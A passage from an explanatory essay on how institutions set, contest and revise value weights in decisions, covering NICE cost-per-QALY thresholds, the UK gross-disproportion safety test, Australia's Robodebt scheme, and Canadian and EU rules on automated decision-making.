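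For two decades, NICE compared this figure with a range of £20,000 to £30,000. In April 2026 the range rose to between £25,000 and £35,000. NICE already approves 91 per cent of the roughly 70 medicines or uses it evaluates each year, and it expects the change to add three to five recommendations a year. According to NICE's plan, it automatically raised the highest price its committee would accept by £5,000 per QALY for medicines whose evaluations it had paused until the change.

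The government, rather than NICE, decided to raise the threshold. Ministers gave themselves the power to direct NICE on it, and NICE accepted that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* links the increase to a December 2025 trade agreement. The new threshold therefore reflects trade and industrial policy as well as a view of what health is worth.

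With a fixed budget, the threshold should equal the budget's shadow price, which is what the NHS would otherwise have to spend to gain one QALY. Karl Claxton and colleagues at the University of York estimated this in 2015 at about £13,000. On that estimate, when the NHS funds a medicine at £30,000 per QALY, other patients lose about 2.3 healthy years for each one the medicine gains. Economists dispute the figure, which comes from comparing spending and death rates across local areas. But the patients who lose being harder to identify than those waiting for the medicine is not enough reason to dismiss it. The 2022 edition of the Treasury's *Green Book*, a manual for judging public projects, used £70,000 per QALY, which is an estimate of what people would pay for health, not of what the NHS would otherwise spend to gain it.

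NICE also gives extra weight to severe illness. It measures severity by comparing the QALYs that patients can expect under current treatment with those they could expect without the disease.

| QALYs lost to the disease | Share of expected QALYs lost | Weight on each QALY gained |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 12 | Less than 85 per cent | 1 |
| 12 to 18 | 85 to 95 per cent | 1.2 |
| 18 or more | 95 per cent or more | 1.7 |

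The column that gives the higher weight applies. A patient who could expect 30 QALYs but will get only 3 loses 27, so the weight is 1.7. An older patient who could expect 6 but will get 0.6 loses the same share, 90 per cent, but only 5.4 QALYs, so the weight is 1.2. A medicine that costs £50,000 per QALY counts as costing about £29,400 with a weight of 1.7, which is within the new range, and about £41,700 with a weight of 1.2, which is above it.

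The committee can also use its judgement. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine below the range should normally pass, while within the range the committee considers other factors, such as how uncertain the evidence is and how innovative the medicine is. For very rare diseases, NICE uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000, because companies find it hard to develop medicines and gather evidence for so few patients. It can also pay more for some cures and for treatments of diseases that involve large health inequalities. These exceptions let a committee take account of things that QALYs omit, but the money spent on each would have bought more QALYs elsewhere.

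### Gross disproportion

British safety law favours precaution. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase the Court of Appeal interpreted in 1949, after a collapsing mine roadway killed a miner named Edwards. The court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In court, the employer has to prove that disproportion.

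An ordinary cost-benefit test rejects a precaution that costs more than its benefit. Here the employer multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor first. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, gives an example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. With a death valued at about £1.34 million, the deaths alone contribute

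20 × £1,340,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,700

Injuries bring the total to about £9,300. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to £93,000 to remove the risk.

No statute fixes the factor. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the factors were 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers, and 10 for high risks. The regulator considers factors above 10 unlikely. This limits precaution in a way that the "heuristics of fear" does not.

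In the server example, a factor of 10 would lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.02 per cent, so the program would isolate the server after an alert with a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. The rule works best when the comparison is between money and safety. If the server ran a hospital's prescriptions, isolating it could also hurt people, and a factor applied only to the harm from intruders would lead to the wrong decision.

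### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an automated system serves a savings target and nobody with authority acts on objections. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year or for a period of employment. The program spread this total evenly over the fortnights.

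Suppose a student earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging spread her earnings to $1,000 in every fortnight, so the program calculated that she had failed to report $1,000 of income each time she claimed. People in her position had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. Officials had previously checked such cases with employers, which took time and limited how many debts they could raise.

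In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 nonetheless stated that no new legislation was needed, and put the savings at more than A$1 billion. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an official who worked on the debts, warned the head of her department about the errors. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that a debt calculated by averaging was invalid. The department did not appeal, but kept using the method. A law firm reached a similar view in 2018, and the department left the firm's advice in draft.

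The government abandoned averaging in November 2019, just before conceding a court case. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The expected savings were a proxy for correct payments, but they rose with every debt, even when the person owed nothing. False debts had no weight until a court case made them expensive. The warnings came early enough and were mostly right, so better detection would not have helped much. Officials needed a reason to act on them, but stopping the scheme would have left a gap in the budget. The commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms, and answer to a body with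 the power to audit them.

### Legal duties on automated decisions

Canada requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a program to make or support certain decisions. The questionnaire covers the reasons for automating and the likely effects on people's rights, health and finances. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as more human involvement and outside review. The assessment has its own weights, because a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. It does not set an acceptable rate of exchange between outcomes such as faster decisions and wrongful refusals.

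Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people some protection against decisions that a program makes alone and that seriously affect them, such as refusing a loan. They can usually contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. A company might instead explain how different data about the person would have changed the outcome, which would let her work out part of an exchange rate.

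The EU AI Act is more explicit about objectives. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for benefits, will have to document what the system is designed to optimise for, how much its parameters matter, and what trade-offs they made to meet the Act's requirements. They will have to give regulators this documentation on request, but the Act does not specify what the weights should be. Public bodies and some companies that use these systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

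An amendment has postponed most of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, 2026). The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document what the model is designed to optimise for, with an exception for many open-source models. As the experiments on exchange rates showed, a developer could meet this duty without knowing how its model trades one good against another.

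The high-risk duties would probably not apply to the server program. They cover safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's introduction excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The company's rate of 2,500 records per hour would then stay an internal matter unless another law applied.

### Setting, contesting and revising the weights

| Weight | Who sets it | Who can contest it | How it changes |
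|---|---|---|---|
| US transport department's value of a statistical life | The department, by a published method | Anyone, when commenting on a rule that uses it | Yearly, with prices and incomes |
| Discount rate in Circular A-4 | OMB, under the president | The public, during the 2023 consultation | By a new circular or a president's order |
| NICE's threshold | Ministers | Parliament and voters; companies can appeal only against decisions on particular medicines | Rarely, with one formal increase since 1999 |
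| Disproportion factor | Employers, guided by the regulator | The regulator and the courts | Through court cases and new guidance |
| Robodebt's implied weight on false debts | Nobody openly | Recipients, one debt at a time | It ended after a court challenge |

People may be able to contest a decision but not the weight used to make it. Carney's ruling cancelled one person's debt, but the program kept producing debts by the same method. A company that appeals against NICE's verdict on its medicine can't ask the appeal panel for a higher threshold. The environmental groups' petition does address the weight, but the groups needed lawyers and economists who could read several hundred pages of analysis.

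An institution can revise a value often without learning anything. The transport department's figure follows a formula, so a highway planner can roughly predict next year's value. The default discount rate, by contrast, changed and changed back within 15 months, mainly because a different party had won the presidency. Voters may reasonably want a say in how much the future counts, but a rate that changes with elections can make it hard to evaluate a power station or a sea wall, which lasts through many of them.

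Changing a weight also hinders public debate less than removing the estimate it applies to. If an agency publishes a rule's yearly costs and benefits, an economist who disagrees with its 7 per cent discount rate can redo the calculation at 2 per cent in a few minutes. But if the agency never estimated how many deaths an air pollution rule would prevent, she first has to model the country's air quality.
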